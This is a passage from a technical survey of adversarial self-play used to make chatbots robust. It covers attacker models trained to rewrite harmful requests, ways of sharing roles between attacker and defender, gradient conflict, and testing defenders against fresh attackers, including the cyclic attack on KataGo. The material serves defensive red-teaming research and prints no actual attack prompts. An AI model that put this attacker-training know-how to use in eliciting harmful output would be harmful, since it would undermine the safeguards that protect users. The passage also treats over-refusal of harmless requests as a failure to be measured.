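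The result may also depend on when variety is measured. A measurement at iteration 12, but not at iteration 24, would have supported the claim that a learning defender preserves variety. Liu and colleagues reported that variety persisted throughout their 200 steps of training, but whether it would have lasted longer is unknown.

GPT-Red's results are better evidence for training against several defenders than for joint training, which they are often taken to support. In early experiments with a single learning defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. Adding defenders with different strengths made it probe each one for its own weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues demonstrated this with nine frozen defenders. When they tried the attacks that had beaten one defender on the other eight, many failed, so the attacker had learned different attacks for different targets.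 This variety came from the mixture of defenders and did not require them to learn. Wallace and colleagues did observe that attackers trained without a learning defender were more prone to collapse, but they published no figures for it.

### Paying the attacker for variety

Slower learning also delays the attacker's loss of variety. When Tava halved the attacker's learning rate, the attacker kept 70.5% of its variety after 24 iterations, but its attacks were less successful. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two methods that keep the attacker's wording unpredictable. One improved variety slightly and was hard to tune, and the other left the dominant strategy unchanged. An attacker can phrase the same idea in many ways, so random wording doesn't produce different strategies.

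Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore propose rewarding attacks whose strategy differs from those the attacker has already used. Like the format bonus, this leaves an otherwise zero-sum contest strategically zero-sum, so the averaging guarantee for no-regret learners still holds. But the bonus moves the equilibrium, as the saboteur's fee for striking A did. The attacker will give up some success for novelty, and the defender will prepare for a wider range of attacks and slightly less for the most damaging one. If the designer keeps the bonus small relative to the reward for a successful attack, the attacker will vary its strategy mainly among attacks that work about equally well.

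## Deciding whether one model plays both roles

A training schedule determines when the attacker and defender learn, but not whether they are the same network. Self-RedTeam uses role alternation, in which a single model attacks in one turn and defends in the next. In alternating updates, by contrast, two separate models take turns learning. Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play keeps one shared model fixed and trains a small add-on for each role.

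| Arrangement | What training changes | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| One model with role alternation | One set of parameters, which learns from both roles | Self-RedTeam, SSP |
| Separate models | A full set of parameters for each player | MAGIC, AdvGame, GPT-Red |
| One frozen model with an add-on per role | Only the add-ons | Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play |

### The update for a shared model

In one exchange, the attacker writes a prompt $y_A$ and the defender writes a reply $y_D$. With role alternation, one network with parameters $\theta$ writes both, and instructions in its input tell it which role to play. The policy-gradient rule then gives the update

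$$g(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, R_A \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_A) + R_D \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_D \mid y_A) \,\big]$$

Each reward multiplies only the text that its own role wrote. In a zero-sum game, where the defender earns $r$ and the attacker earns $-r$, this becomes

$$g(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_D \mid y_A) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_A)\big) \big]$$

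When an attack succeeds, $r$ is negative, so the update makes the harmful reply less likely and the attack more likely. When the defender resists, the update makes the defender's reply more likely and the attack less likely. Two separate models would each receive one of these two terms. Sharing a model only means that both terms change the same parameters.

La Malfa and colleagues, who introduced Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, derive the second formula by adding the gradients of the two roles' objectives. But they define these objectives as exact negatives of each other, so the gradients sum to zero. The formula is right only because each reward applies to its own role's text.

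A training program written for a single agent can easily make the mistake of weighting every token in the exchange by the total reward, $R_A + R_D$. In a zero-sum game the total is always 0, so the model learns nothing. In Self-RedTeam, the contest scores would cancel and leave only the bonuses, so the model would learn to follow the format and keep the seed's intent but would learn nothing about safety.

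In a general-sum game, training a shared model on the two roles' total reward teaches the roles to collude. In the guard game, the thief gains 3 from a successful strike at B, and the defender loses only 1. No other outcome has a higher total, so the model would learn to strike B as the thief and leave B open as the defender.

Weighting the two rewards unequally doesn't help. In SSP the rewards add up to 1, and the attacker's reward has a weight $\lambda$, so the weighted total is $1 - (1-\lambda)\,r_{\text{att}}$. If every token received this total as its reward, the attacker would learn to fail when $\lambda$ is below 1.

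### When the two roles cancel exactly

Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* that one version of self-play cancels the update even though it scores each role separately. Their model reads the payoff table of a zero-sum game and writes a single answer containing a mixed strategy for each player. This version of self-play scores each answer twice, with reward $r$ for the row player and $-r$ for the column player. GRPO then normalises all the rewards as one group, subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation.

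Suppose the model writes two answers, which earn the row player 0.7 and 0.1. Under zero-sum scoring, the column player receives -0.7 and -0.1, so the group contains four rewards, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Answer | Reward as row player | Reward as column player | Normalised rewards | Total weight on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | −0.7 | 1.4 and −1.4 | 0 |
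| Second | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 and −0.2 | 0 |

Both weights multiply the gradient of the same text, so they cancel. This holds for any number of answers and any rewards, in every batch and not just on average. Only the drift penalty has an effect.

Normalising the two roles' rewards separately would not help here. The two answers would get row rewards of 1 and −1 and column rewards of −1 and 1, which would cancel again because the same text serves both roles.

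The theorem therefore doesn't apply to an ordinary attack game, in which the attacker's prompt and the defender's reply are different texts with different gradients. Nie, Luo and colleagues also exclude from the theorem separate copies of the policy and groups that treat the roles asymmetrically. They instead drop the contest and reward each answer for low exploitability, which a program can compute from the payoff table. After training on two-by-two and three-by-three tables, the model's success rate on five-by-five tables rose from 2% to an average of 37% across three runs, which ranged from 14% to 58%. This method doesn't work for chatbot attacks, because no program can compute a chatbot's exploitability.

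### A separate baseline for each role

The usual advice for shared models is to give each role its own baseline. Suppose the winner of each exchange scores 1, the loser scores −1, and the defender resists nine attacks in ten. The defender then averages 0.8 and the attacker −0.8, so a baseline pooled across both roles is 0.

| Outcome | Role | Weight with a pooled baseline | Weight with the role's own baseline |
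|---|---|---|---|
| Defender resists | Defender | 1 | 0.2 |
| Defender resists | Attacker | −1 | −0.2 |
| Attack succeeds | Defender | −1 | −1.8 |
| Attack succeeds | Attacker | 1 | 1.8 |

The pooled baseline gives a routine refusal as much weight as a rare failure. Separate baselines concentrate the update on the one exchange in ten that went differently and reduce the average squared weight from 1 to 0.36, which makes the update less noisy.

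SPIRAL, a system for training language models through self-play in zero-sum games, uses this method. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Impasse*, give its formula as

$$A_p(\tau) = R_p(\tau) - b_p$$

where $R_p(\tau)$ is the reward of role $p$ in game $\tau$ and $b_p$ is an estimate of that role's average reward. They explain that many games favour one role, for example the player who moves first, and they call the gradients from a shared baseline biased. Strictly, a constant baseline changes only the noise in the gradient, not its average.

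Self-RedTeam also divides each role's weights by their own standard deviation, and Liu and colleagues found the role-specific normalisation critical for a single model to learn from opposite rewards. In a purely zero-sum contest, the two roles' scores have the same spread, so the division doesn't change their relative influence on the network. With general-sum rewards, the spreads can differ. If the attacker's rewards ranged four times as widely as the defender's, the attacker's updates would dominate the shared network without the division.

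Training can stall even with separate baselines. If the defender always wins, each role's reward always equals its baseline, so every weight is 0. Wang, Luo and colleagues saw this happen in conversational games such as negotiation, where nearly all matches eventually ended the same way. The model's training reward kept rising, but its win rate against a fixed outside opponent fell.

DEPT detects the stall by tracking two running averages of each role's reward, one fast and one slow. When the two averages agree and nearly all matches end the same way, DEPT starts to change the baselines. It sets the baseline for the most common outcome to the highest value the role's fast average has reached, and the baseline for other outcomes to the lowest.

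Suppose an attacker that now always loses once averaged 0, so the defender's average has ranged from 0 to 1. At full strength, the attacker's weight for another loss changes from 0 to −1, which pushes it away from its usual behavior, while its weight for a rare win stays at 2. The defender's weight for a rare loss changes from −2 to −1. The difference between winning and losing grows from 2 to 3 for the attacker and shrinks from 2 to 1 for the defender, so the losing side learns from a stronger signal.

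With a four-billion-parameter model, DEPT had a higher average win rate than SPIRAL against three commercial models in all three games tested. The rate rose from 45.9% to 56.7% in a game where players trick the opponent into saying a secret word, from 16.8% to 32.4% in negotiation, and from 27.7% to 34.1% in bargaining over a fixed sum. None of these games has an attacker and a defender, but the same stall can occur when a defender learns to refuse every attack.

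### What the roles can learn from each other

The main argument for having one model play both roles is that knowing how to attack helps it defend, and vice versa. Erdős-Selfridge-Spencer games show how close the two skills can be. In these games, an attacker tries to move a piece to the top of a ladder. Each turn, the attacker splits its pieces into two groups, the defender destroys one group, and the surviving pieces climb one rung. A piece $k$ rungs from the top is worth $2^{-k}$. The defender should destroy the more valuable group, so the attacker should make the two groups equally valuable.

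A network that can tell which of two groups is more dangerous can also find the attacker's best split, by adjusting the groups until it rates them about equally dangerous. Raghu, Irpan and colleagues (2017) used this in *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Solve Erdos-Selfridge-Spencer Games?* to train a single network by self-play, searching over its judgements to choose the attacker's moves.

Attacking and defending a chatbot have less in common. An attacker has to hide what makes a request look harmful, and a defender has to detect the harm anyway, so some of what a model learns in one role should help in the other. However, the defender also has to write a good reply, which the attacker never practises. Liu and colleagues made comparisons with training one role alone, but these can't show whether the attacker should share the defender's parameters.

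Sharing one model between the two roles also requires little extra compute. According to Liu and colleagues, Self-RedTeam needs no more GPU memory than training the defender alone. When both methods also trained on example answers, training an eight-billion-parameter Llama model took 3 hours 32 minutes with Self-RedTeam and 3 hours 35 minutes for the defender alone.

A shared model also creates its own curriculum, since any improvement gives it a stronger opponent. Separate models that learn together create a similar curriculum for each other. With a shared model, the designer doesn't have to find two models of similar strength, but the model may still be much better at one role than the other.

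Safety training can cause that imbalance. Wen and colleagues found that an ordinary Llama model often refused when asked to play the attacker and rewrite harmful requests, so they first trained MAGIC's attacker on example rewrites. These examples didn't affect the defender because it is a separate model. If one model played both roles, the same examples would teach attack writing to the chatbot that the developer plans to release.

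Using the untrained model as a weak attacker gave Wen and colleagues a more cautious defender than the full method did. This defender failed on only 8.0% of WildJailbreak's adversarial harmful requests, compared with 19.8% for the full method, but it answered only 87.6% of the benchmark's harmless requests that look like attacks, compared with 96.8%.

Role alternation can also leave attack skill in the released product. The deployed defender is the same model that was trained to attack, so a user might be able to elicit attacks with suitable instructions. If the attacker is a separate model or add-on, the developer can keep it private.

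### Do the two roles' gradients conflict?

Wen and colleagues say that sharing parameters inevitably causes gradient conflict, since the two roles pull the same network in opposite directions. The size of the effect matters more than its existence. Let $g_D$ be the defender's part of the shared update and $g_A$ the attacker's. After a small step of size $\eta$ along $g_D + g_A$, the defender's score against the previous attacker changes by about

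$$\eta\,\big(\lVert g_D \rVert^2 + g_D \cdot g_A\big)$$

The first term is the defender's own progress, and the second is the effect of the attacker's learning on the defender. Learning to attack makes the model a better defender if $g_D \cdot g_A$ is positive and undoes some of the defender's progress if it is negative. Researchers usually measure this effect with the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. For gradients of equal length, a cosine of −0.01 reduces the defender's progress by 1%.

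At −1 the two roles block each other completely. Suppose a single parameter $\theta$ controls both sides of the guard game, so that the defender guards A with probability $0.8 + \theta$ and the saboteur strikes it with probability $0.2 + \theta$. If $\theta$ is positive, the defender's gradient pushes it up and the saboteur's pushes it down by the same amount, so it never reaches the only equilibrium, $\theta = 0$. A language model has billions of parameters and its instructions include its role, so it can represent two very different policies, and any interference between the roles comes from how it learns.

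La Malfa and colleagues measured the interference in an appendix to the mosaic paper. They used a Qwen model to play one conversation for each of 250 harmful goals and 250 harmless prompts, then computed the gradient each role would have received in training. The table shows the average cosine between the two roles' gradients.

| Who played the roles | Parameters in which the gradients were compared | Harmful goals | Harmless prompts |
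|---|---|---|---|
| The base model | Shared | −0.00998 | −0.00663 |
| Separately trained add-ons | Shared | −0.00505 | −0.00738 |
| Separately trained add-ons | Each role's own add-on | −0.00012 | −0.00005 |

Two unrelated gradients would typically have a cosine within about 0.003 of zero in the shared parameters. The averages in the first two rows are significantly below zero because they cover hundreds of conversations. When the base model played both roles, 66% of conversations had a negative cosine, versus the 50% expected by chance. The averages in the last row are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

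That row is weak evidence. Its cosine compares two add-ons that have the same shape but separate parameters, so it couldn't reveal interference. The add-ons can't interfere directly because updating one doesn't change the other.

La Malfa and colleagues conclude that the conflict is structural to self-play, and their controls support part of this. When they ignored the rewards and made each role's text more likely, the average cosine between the two roles' gradients was 0.059, so the gradients were slightly similar. When they used only the final verdict as the reward, the cosine on harmful goals was −0.057, almost the exact opposite. This would be expected if the two roles' weights have opposite signs, because reversing one of two similar gradients makes them opposed. Zero-sum rewards therefore tend to produce conflict wherever the two roles' texts have similar gradients.

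The size of the conflict depends on how the roles are rewarded. It was about six times smaller with the rewards used in training, which spread credit over the turns of a conversation, than with the final verdict alone. The paper attributes the conflict on harmless prompts to its own reward table, which gives the attacker −1 whatever the defender does and the defender 1 for a helpful answer. With general-sum scoring, some outcomes reward or penalise both roles, as when an agent abandons its work and both sides lose. In those cases the two gradients would tend to agree.

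The measured conflict is also small. By the paper's calculation, applying both updates together loses 0.9% of the squared length of their sum. The two roles' gradients may be more strongly opposed when averaged over a whole batch, because the gradient from a single conversation is very noisy and noise pushes cosines towards zero. The measurements come from one model at one point in training, and the mosaic paper trains no shared model for comparison, so it is still unknown whether a conflict of this size produces a worse defender.

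### Separating the roles

In MAGIC, Wen and colleagues use separate models for the attacker and defender and train them in turn. While the defender trains, the attacker writes one prompt per seed and the defender trains on several replies to it. While the attacker trains, it writes several prompts per seed and the frozen defender answers each one. AdvGame also uses two language models, but trains them jointly. GPT-Red trains one attacker alongside a collection of defenders, which wouldn't be possible with a single shared model.

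A second full model is expensive. In the mosaic experiments, a single copy of the largest model took 72 GB of memory, and the training program and the text generator each needed one. Add-ons avoid most of this cost. The usual kind is a LoRA adapter, which leaves a weight matrix $W$ unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

A 4,000 by 4,000 matrix has 16 million entries. If $B$ and $A$ are 32 wide, they have 256,000 entries in total, or 1.6% as many. In the mosaic experiments, the adapters and the data needed to train them added only about 0.5 GB.

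Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play gives the attacker and the defender separate adapters on the same frozen model. La Malfa and colleagues wanted to keep the stability of self-play on one model while preventing the attacker's updates from changing the defender. They argue that a shared model can become consistent with itself, producing attacks that no longer put pressure on the defender. When their models played against Self-RedTeam's, their attackers had a success rate around 10% higher than Self-RedTeam's, and the difference was around 15% when both attacked the same untrained Qwen model.

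Those results fit the argument for separating the roles, but they don't isolate the effect of separation. Self-RedTeam trains every parameter of the model, while Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play trains only small adapters, so the methods differ in how much of the model can change as well as in whether the roles are separated. Comparing one adapter trained on both roles with two separate adapters would isolate the effect.

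La Malfa and colleagues extend the method to longer conversations in the mosaic paper and prove that the two adapters' updates never change the same parameters. They also prove that a small enough step improves the defender against the current attacker. This second result holds for any smooth objective, but it doesn't guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium or produce a safe defender. The two roles still affect each other through the conversations they produce, as two separate models would.

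Separate adapters also let the designer choose different training settings for each role. In the mosaic paper's Qwen and DeepSeek runs, the attacker's learning rate was three times the defender's, so the defender learned more slowly, like the leader in SMIDA. AdvGRPO, which also uses adapters, penalises drift twice as heavily for the attacker as for the defender. A shared network has only one learning rate, although the designer can still weight the two roles' rewards differently.

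The drawback is that a frozen base can't transfer what one role learns to the other during training. Both adapters start from the same general knowledge, but the attacker's discoveries reach the defender only through the attacks it sends. If attack skill helps a model defend, this arrangement loses that benefit.

Model size may affect which arrangement works better. Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play had its clearest advantage over Self-RedTeam on the smaller Qwen models and was only competitive with it at 14 billion parameters. A larger network may have enough capacity to learn both roles without much interference, but La Malfa and colleagues didn't vary size independently of the other differences between the two methods.

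## Testing the trained agents

However the designer arranges the roles, training produces a defender and a record of the rewards both sides earned. That record covers only the attacker that trained alongside the defender, so the designer has to test the defender separately to learn how it would perform against other attackers.

### Why training curves mislead

When an agent learns alone, a reward that rises and then levels off usually means the agent has learned about as much as it can. In a zero-sum game between two learners, a flat reward can also mean that they are circling the equilibrium or that one has stopped learning.

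In the guard game's equilibrium, the defender guards A 80% of the time and the saboteur strikes it 20% of the time. Suppose the agents circle this equilibrium, with each rate swinging 10 percentage points either way. The defender's average loss then stays between 0.775 and 0.825, so the loss curve looks almost flat. But when the defender guards A 70% of the time, an attacker that exploited this policy could inflict a loss of 1.2.

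A pair of agents whose training has stalled can look even better. If the defender always guards B and the saboteur always strikes B, the defender's loss stays at 0, but a saboteur that struck A would inflict a loss of 4 every time.

In a general-sum game, both rewards can rise while the defender gets weaker against attackers it didn't train against. Suppose the thief first picks between targets A and B at random, and the defender guards each half the time. The defender loses 1.25 on average and the thief earns 1. Later, the thief always strikes B and the defender guards A only 40% of the time. Both now do better, with the defender losing 0.4 and the thief earning 1.2. But the defender's loss to an attacker that always strikes A has grown from 2.0 to 2.4.

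### Playing current agents against past ones

The test that needs the least compute is to save copies of both agents during training and play every saved defender against every saved attacker. The table below shows the defender's average loss for two pairs saved while the agents' strategies were cycling in the guard game.

| | Round 1 attacker, always strikes B | Round 2 attacker, always strikes A |
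|---|---|---|
| Round 1 defender, guards A 90% of the time | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Round 2 defender, guards A 70% of the time | 0.7 | 1.2 |

The newer attacker beats the newer defender but does worse than its predecessor against the older defender. If the attackers had been improving, the newer one would have scored higher than its predecessor against both defenders, as newer attackers nearly always did when OpenAI ran this check on GPT-Red.

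The table can reveal circling, but it compares only agents from the same training run, which may all share a weakness. The developers of KataGo, a Go program that learns by playing itself, rate their networks this way. According to KataGo's training site, the rating games use a variety of networks to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects, but the ratings may still be slightly inflated because the networks play only each other.

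### Training a fresh attacker against a frozen defender

The designer can also freeze the defender and train a new attacker solely to beat it, as Littman did in the soccer game. The result gives a lower bound on the defender's exploitability:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi_D) = v - \min_{\pi_A} u_D(\pi_D, \pi_A) \;\ge\; v - u_D(\pi_D, \hat\pi_A)$$

Here $v$ is the minimax value of the game and $\hat\pi_A$ is the attacker that training produced. The inequality holds because no trained attacker can do more damage than the strongest possible attacker.

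In the guard game, $v$ is −0.8. If the defender guards A 70% of the time, the bound depends on how well the test attacker has learned:

| What the test attacker learned | Defender's average payoff | Lower bound on exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Always strike A (the best response) | −1.20 | 0.40 |
| Strike A 90% of the time | −1.15 | 0.35 |
| Strike A half the time | −0.95 | 0.15 |
| Always strike B | −0.70 | None, since −0.10 is below zero |

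A large bound proves that the defender is weak, but a small one may mean either that the defender is strong or that the attacker trained badly. A tester should therefore train the attacker from several starting points and report how much training it had.

In large games the tester may not know the value $v$. If both players in a Go match take each colour equally often, the game is symmetric and its value is a 50% win rate, so if an attacker wins 97% of games, the defender is exploitable by at least 47 percentage points. In an asymmetric game, the tester can compare the new attacker with the defender's training partner. If the new attacker does better against the defender than the partner does, the two trained agents were not at an equilibrium.

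Training an attacker can take a lot of compute. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that takes less. Instead of training an attacker, MADRID searches for situations in which the defender plays badly.

### Robots that lose to an opponent on the floor

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) tested whether self-play in a zero-sum game leaves agents with few weaknesses, as might be expected when each agent keeps training against opponents that try to beat it. The study used simulated robots that other researchers had trained against old versions of their opponents. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues froze each robot's policy and trained a new attacker against it, using less than 3% as many training steps as the robot had.

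In one contest, a humanoid runner has to get past a blocker to reach a finish line. The ordinary blocker stopped the runner in 47% of games. The new attacker stopped the runner in 86%, although the attacker never stood up. It fell to the ground in contorted positions, and the runner then fell over without being touched.

The attacker won by affecting what the runner observed. When Gleave and colleagues hid the attacker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of games against it. Hiding the ordinary blocker's position made the runner do worse against that blocker, and it lost 78% of games. Unfamiliar behaviour alone doesn't explain the attack's success, because opponents that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of games in this contest.

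The attack's success varied by game and by opponent. In humanoid sumo, where falling over means losing, the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One opponent fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but the attacker won only 62% and 45% of games against two others, less than ordinary opponents did. The attack did poorly in sumo between four-legged robots, where each robot observes fewer numbers describing its opponent's body.

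Gleave and colleagues then retrained the runner against the attacker, whose win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. They next trained a new attacker against the retrained runner, and it won at least as often as the first one had before the retraining. The new attacker exploited a different weakness by lying on the ground and tripping the runner.

### Superhuman Go programs and the cyclic attack

The robots were not especially skilled, so perhaps a stronger defender would be harder to exploit. KataGo was a good test because it plays Go far better than any human. The game is also strictly zero-sum, so any win for the attacker is a loss for the defender.

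In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained attackers against frozen KataGo networks. Their first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, that is, choosing its moves without looking ahead. It got KataGo to pass early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. After the researchers added a hand-written rule about when KataGo may pass, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

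They repeated the attack against the patched program and got a different attacker, which lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture. The cyclic attacker won 97.3% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions, or visits, per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well above human strength. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

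The cyclic attacker beats the champion but loses to human amateurs, so it isn't a strong Go player. Wang and colleagues treat this as part of the evidence that the attacker exploits a specific weakness in the champion, since a better all-round player could win without finding one.

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions typical of the attack. The original attacker soon won almost no games. After more training against the defended networks, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings of stones.

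Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. One was iterated training, in which KataGo and an attacker took turns learning for nine rounds, and 18% of KataGo's training games in each round were against the latest attacker. The other replaced KataGo's neural network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The table also includes a figure from *Beyond the Board*, the same group's summary.

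| Defence | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| Attack positions, May 2023 network | 4,096 | 47% |
| Attack positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same network | 65,536 | 27% |
| Attack positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, against the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, against a fresh attacker | 512 | 81% |
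| The same fresh attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The nine rounds show that testing against past opponents is not enough. With at least 16 visits, each version of KataGo beat the attackers from earlier rounds, so the table showed steady progress. But Tseng and colleagues trained the fresh attacker without access to the intermediate versions, using less than 5% of the final defender's computing power, and it won 81% of its games at 512 visits with another variant of the ring attack.

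Another attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits without using a variant of the ring. It won by getting KataGo to give away two stones for no reason.

The defences did make attacks harder. The fresh attacker in the nine-round experiment stopped improving at high visits, whereas the original attacker had quickly learned to beat the undefended program at high visits. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computing power, and that finding new attacks took 18 times as much as training the defender against them. They suspect that the weakness comes from self-play against an identical opponent, which may never produce the positions that would expose it. They suggest PSRO, which trains against a population of opponents, or the method behind DeepNash, but did not test either.

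The newest network in their tests dates from May 2024. KataGo has since released stronger ones, and the Go analysis service AI Sensei announced a new transformer design in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*. Greater strength in ordinary play doesn't show whether the weakness remains. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, South Korea's top player, started with a two-stone advantage against KataGo, lost the first game and won the second, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). A month later, former world champion Ke Jie claimed in a livestream that people can beat the best programs by playing deliberately foolish moves, even after giving them nine stones, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). His claim isn't a measured test, but it fits an earlier result in which one of Wang and colleagues' co-authors, a Go expert, learned the ring attack from game records and beat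 a KataGo bot that had a nine-stone advantage.

### What to pay the test attacker

Many games, unlike Go, are not strictly zero-sum. The designer may give both players the same penalty for a draw, or give them points during play for building up their own side. An attacker that maximises only its own reward may then earn a lot while doing little harm to the defender, in which case the test will overrate the defender.

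Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, add the defender's expected score to the attacker's objective:

$$\max_{\pi_A} \; \big( V_A(\pi_A) - V_D(\pi_A) \big)$$

$V_A$ and $V_D$ are the expected total rewards of the attacker and the frozen defender. In a zero-sum game, $V_D = -V_A$, so the objective $V_A - V_D$ equals $2V_A$, and the best attacker policy is the same as when maximizing $V_A$ alone. In a general-sum game, the attacker also benefits under this objective from lowering the defender's reward, even when its own reward doesn't increase.

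For example, the earlier defender in the guard game guards A 40% of the time. A thief that maximises its own reward strikes B and earns 1.2, so the test measures a loss of 0.4 for the defender. The difference between the thief's reward and the defender's is 1.2 + 0.4 = 1.6 at B and 0.6 + 2.4 = 3.0 at A. An attacker trained on this difference therefore strikes A, and the test measures a loss of 2.4.

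Guo and colleagues compared their attacker with the one by Gleave and colleagues, which maximises only its own reward, in four robot contests and the strategy video game StarCraft II. The table shows the share of games that the frozen defender won or drew.

| Game | Attacker maximises its own reward | Attacker maximises the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Soccer penalty shootout | 45% | 14% |
| Runner and blocker | 48% | 26% |
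| Humanoid sumo | 65% | 53% |
| Four-legged sumo | 91% | 86% |
| StarCraft II | 64% | 2% |

The biggest gain was in StarCraft II, where the attacker's win rate rose from 31% to 98%. Guo and colleagues explain that this game gives many intermediate rewards, which an attacker can collect without much effect on the defender.

The change in four-legged sumo was small and the new attacker rarely won, but it learned to jump out of the ring without touching its opponent, which the rules count as a draw. If a draw gives both sides −1 and a defeat gives the loser −1 and the winner 1, an attacker that counts only its own reward has no reason to prefer a draw to a defeat. The new attacker prefers the draw because the difference between its reward and its opponent's is 0 for a draw and −2 for a defeat. It won or drew about 88% of its games.

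The choice of test attacker also affected later training. When Guo and colleagues retrained a StarCraft II defender against the older attacker, it won or drew 87% of games against that attacker but only 4% against the new one. A defender retrained against the new attacker won or drew 89% of games against it and 99% against the older one.

The difference is still not a pure measure of the defender's worst case. If a successful strike at B gave the thief 10 instead of 3, the difference would be 4.4 at B and 3.0 at A, and the attacker would go back to B. A tester who wants only the worst case can reward the attacker solely with the negative of the defender's score. This test can also demand too much of the defender. Gleave and colleagues kept to zero-sum games because even the best policy may be exploitable in a cooperative activity such as driving.

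Guo and colleagues' attacker also has to see the defender's rewards at every step, which an outsider often can't. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) replaces those rewards with visible signs of failure, such as damage to the defender and delays to its task. The attackers affect the defender only through the shared environment and don't fight it. They cut the defender's win rate by 87% to 96% in four StarCraft II scenarios, and by 80% and 40% in two driving simulations.

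### A defence that searches for an equilibrium

Retraining against each new attacker is not guaranteed to end, as the nine rounds with KataGo suggest. *PATROL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, USENIX Security 2023) proposes searching directly for a Nash equilibrium of the zero-sum game, where the defender is guaranteed at least the minimax value against any attacker.

PATROL keeps a small pool of policies for each side, two per side in the main experiments, and repeats these steps for every pair:

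1. Find the attacker in the pool that does the most damage to this defender, and the defender that does best against this attacker.
2. Train the defender against that attacker, and the attacker against that defender, for a fixed number of updates.
3. Update the network that estimates the expected score of the pair.

At the end of training, PATROL plays the pools against each other and keeps the strongest policy on each side. It always trains against the hardest opponent it has, rather than the current or a random past opponent as in self-play.

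Guo and colleagues prove that the resulting pair $(\pi_D^*, \pi_A^*)$ converges to an approximate equilibrium:

$$u_D(\pi_D, \pi_A^*) - \epsilon \;\le\; u_D(\pi_D^*, \pi_A^*) \;\le\; u_D(\pi_D^*, \pi_A) + \epsilon \quad \text{for all } \pi_D, \pi_A$$

The right-hand inequality means that no attacker can push the defender's score more than $\epsilon$ below its score against $\pi_A^*$. The error $\epsilon$ comes from estimating the expected score and shrinks with more training games.

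The proof covers two-player zero-sum games and requires a bounded learning rate and a smooth estimate of the expected score. It doesn't cover the general-sum games that motivated the 2021 attack, because it relies on one side's value being the negative of the other's. It also describes the result of training only in the limit, so a finite run can stop short of that result. A pool of two policies may contain no strong attacker, and a defender that beats everything in the pool may still lose to an attacker outside it. The designer therefore needs to test a trained PATROL defender with a fresh attacker.

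Guo and colleagues tested agents trained with PATROL against two existing attack methods and report that they resisted both better than self-play agents did, in simulated robots, Pong and StarCraft II. They began with seven small games whose equilibrium they knew exactly, such as matching pennies. Such games are a useful first check for any training method because the tester can measure the error itself rather than a lower bound on it.

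### Attackers and judges from outside the training

A fresh attacker from the designer's own training program may miss the same weaknesses that program does, so the designer should also test against attackers that other people built. The simplest option is a fixed collection of known attacks, but it can badly understate a weakness. Wang and colleagues' ring attacker, trained only on KataGo, won 6.1% of games against another strong program, Leela Zero, and 3.5% against a third, ELF OpenGo. Yet a person who had learned the idea and could adapt it beat Leela Zero even when the program searched 100,000 positions per move.

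For chatbots, the stronger test is to run published attack programs directly on the finished model, so that the programs can adjust to its answers. Paulus and colleagues ran three such programs, and which of two trained defenders looked safer depended on the program.

The test also needs a judge that was not used in training. Suppose the training judge always misses one kind of harmful reply, and the defender gives that kind of reply to 10% of attacks. The measured attack success rate will be 0% with the training judge and 10% with a judge that catches those replies. Having people read a sample of the exchanges guards against mistakes that both judges make. It also shows how the attacker wins, which is useful even when a program keeps the score. By watching games, researchers learned that one Go attacker was winning through an early pass and that a sumo robot was jumping out of the ring.

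### Ordinary work

The last test measures how well the defender plays against ordinary opponents. Gleave and colleagues' runner, retrained only against the attacker that lies on the floor, lost its skill against the ordinary blocker. When the retraining included both opponents, the ordinary blocker won 57% of games, up from 48% before retraining. Retraining doesn't always weaken play against ordinary opponents. In Guo and colleagues' 2021 experiments, which also mixed in normal games, the StarCraft II defender's win rate against ordinary opponents rose from 46% to 83% after retraining, while the runner's went from 60% to 59%.

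For a chatbot, the tester has to measure over-refusal on ordinary requests as well as on harmless ones that look suspicious. They also have to measure answer quality separately, since a model can answer every harmless question badly without refusing any.

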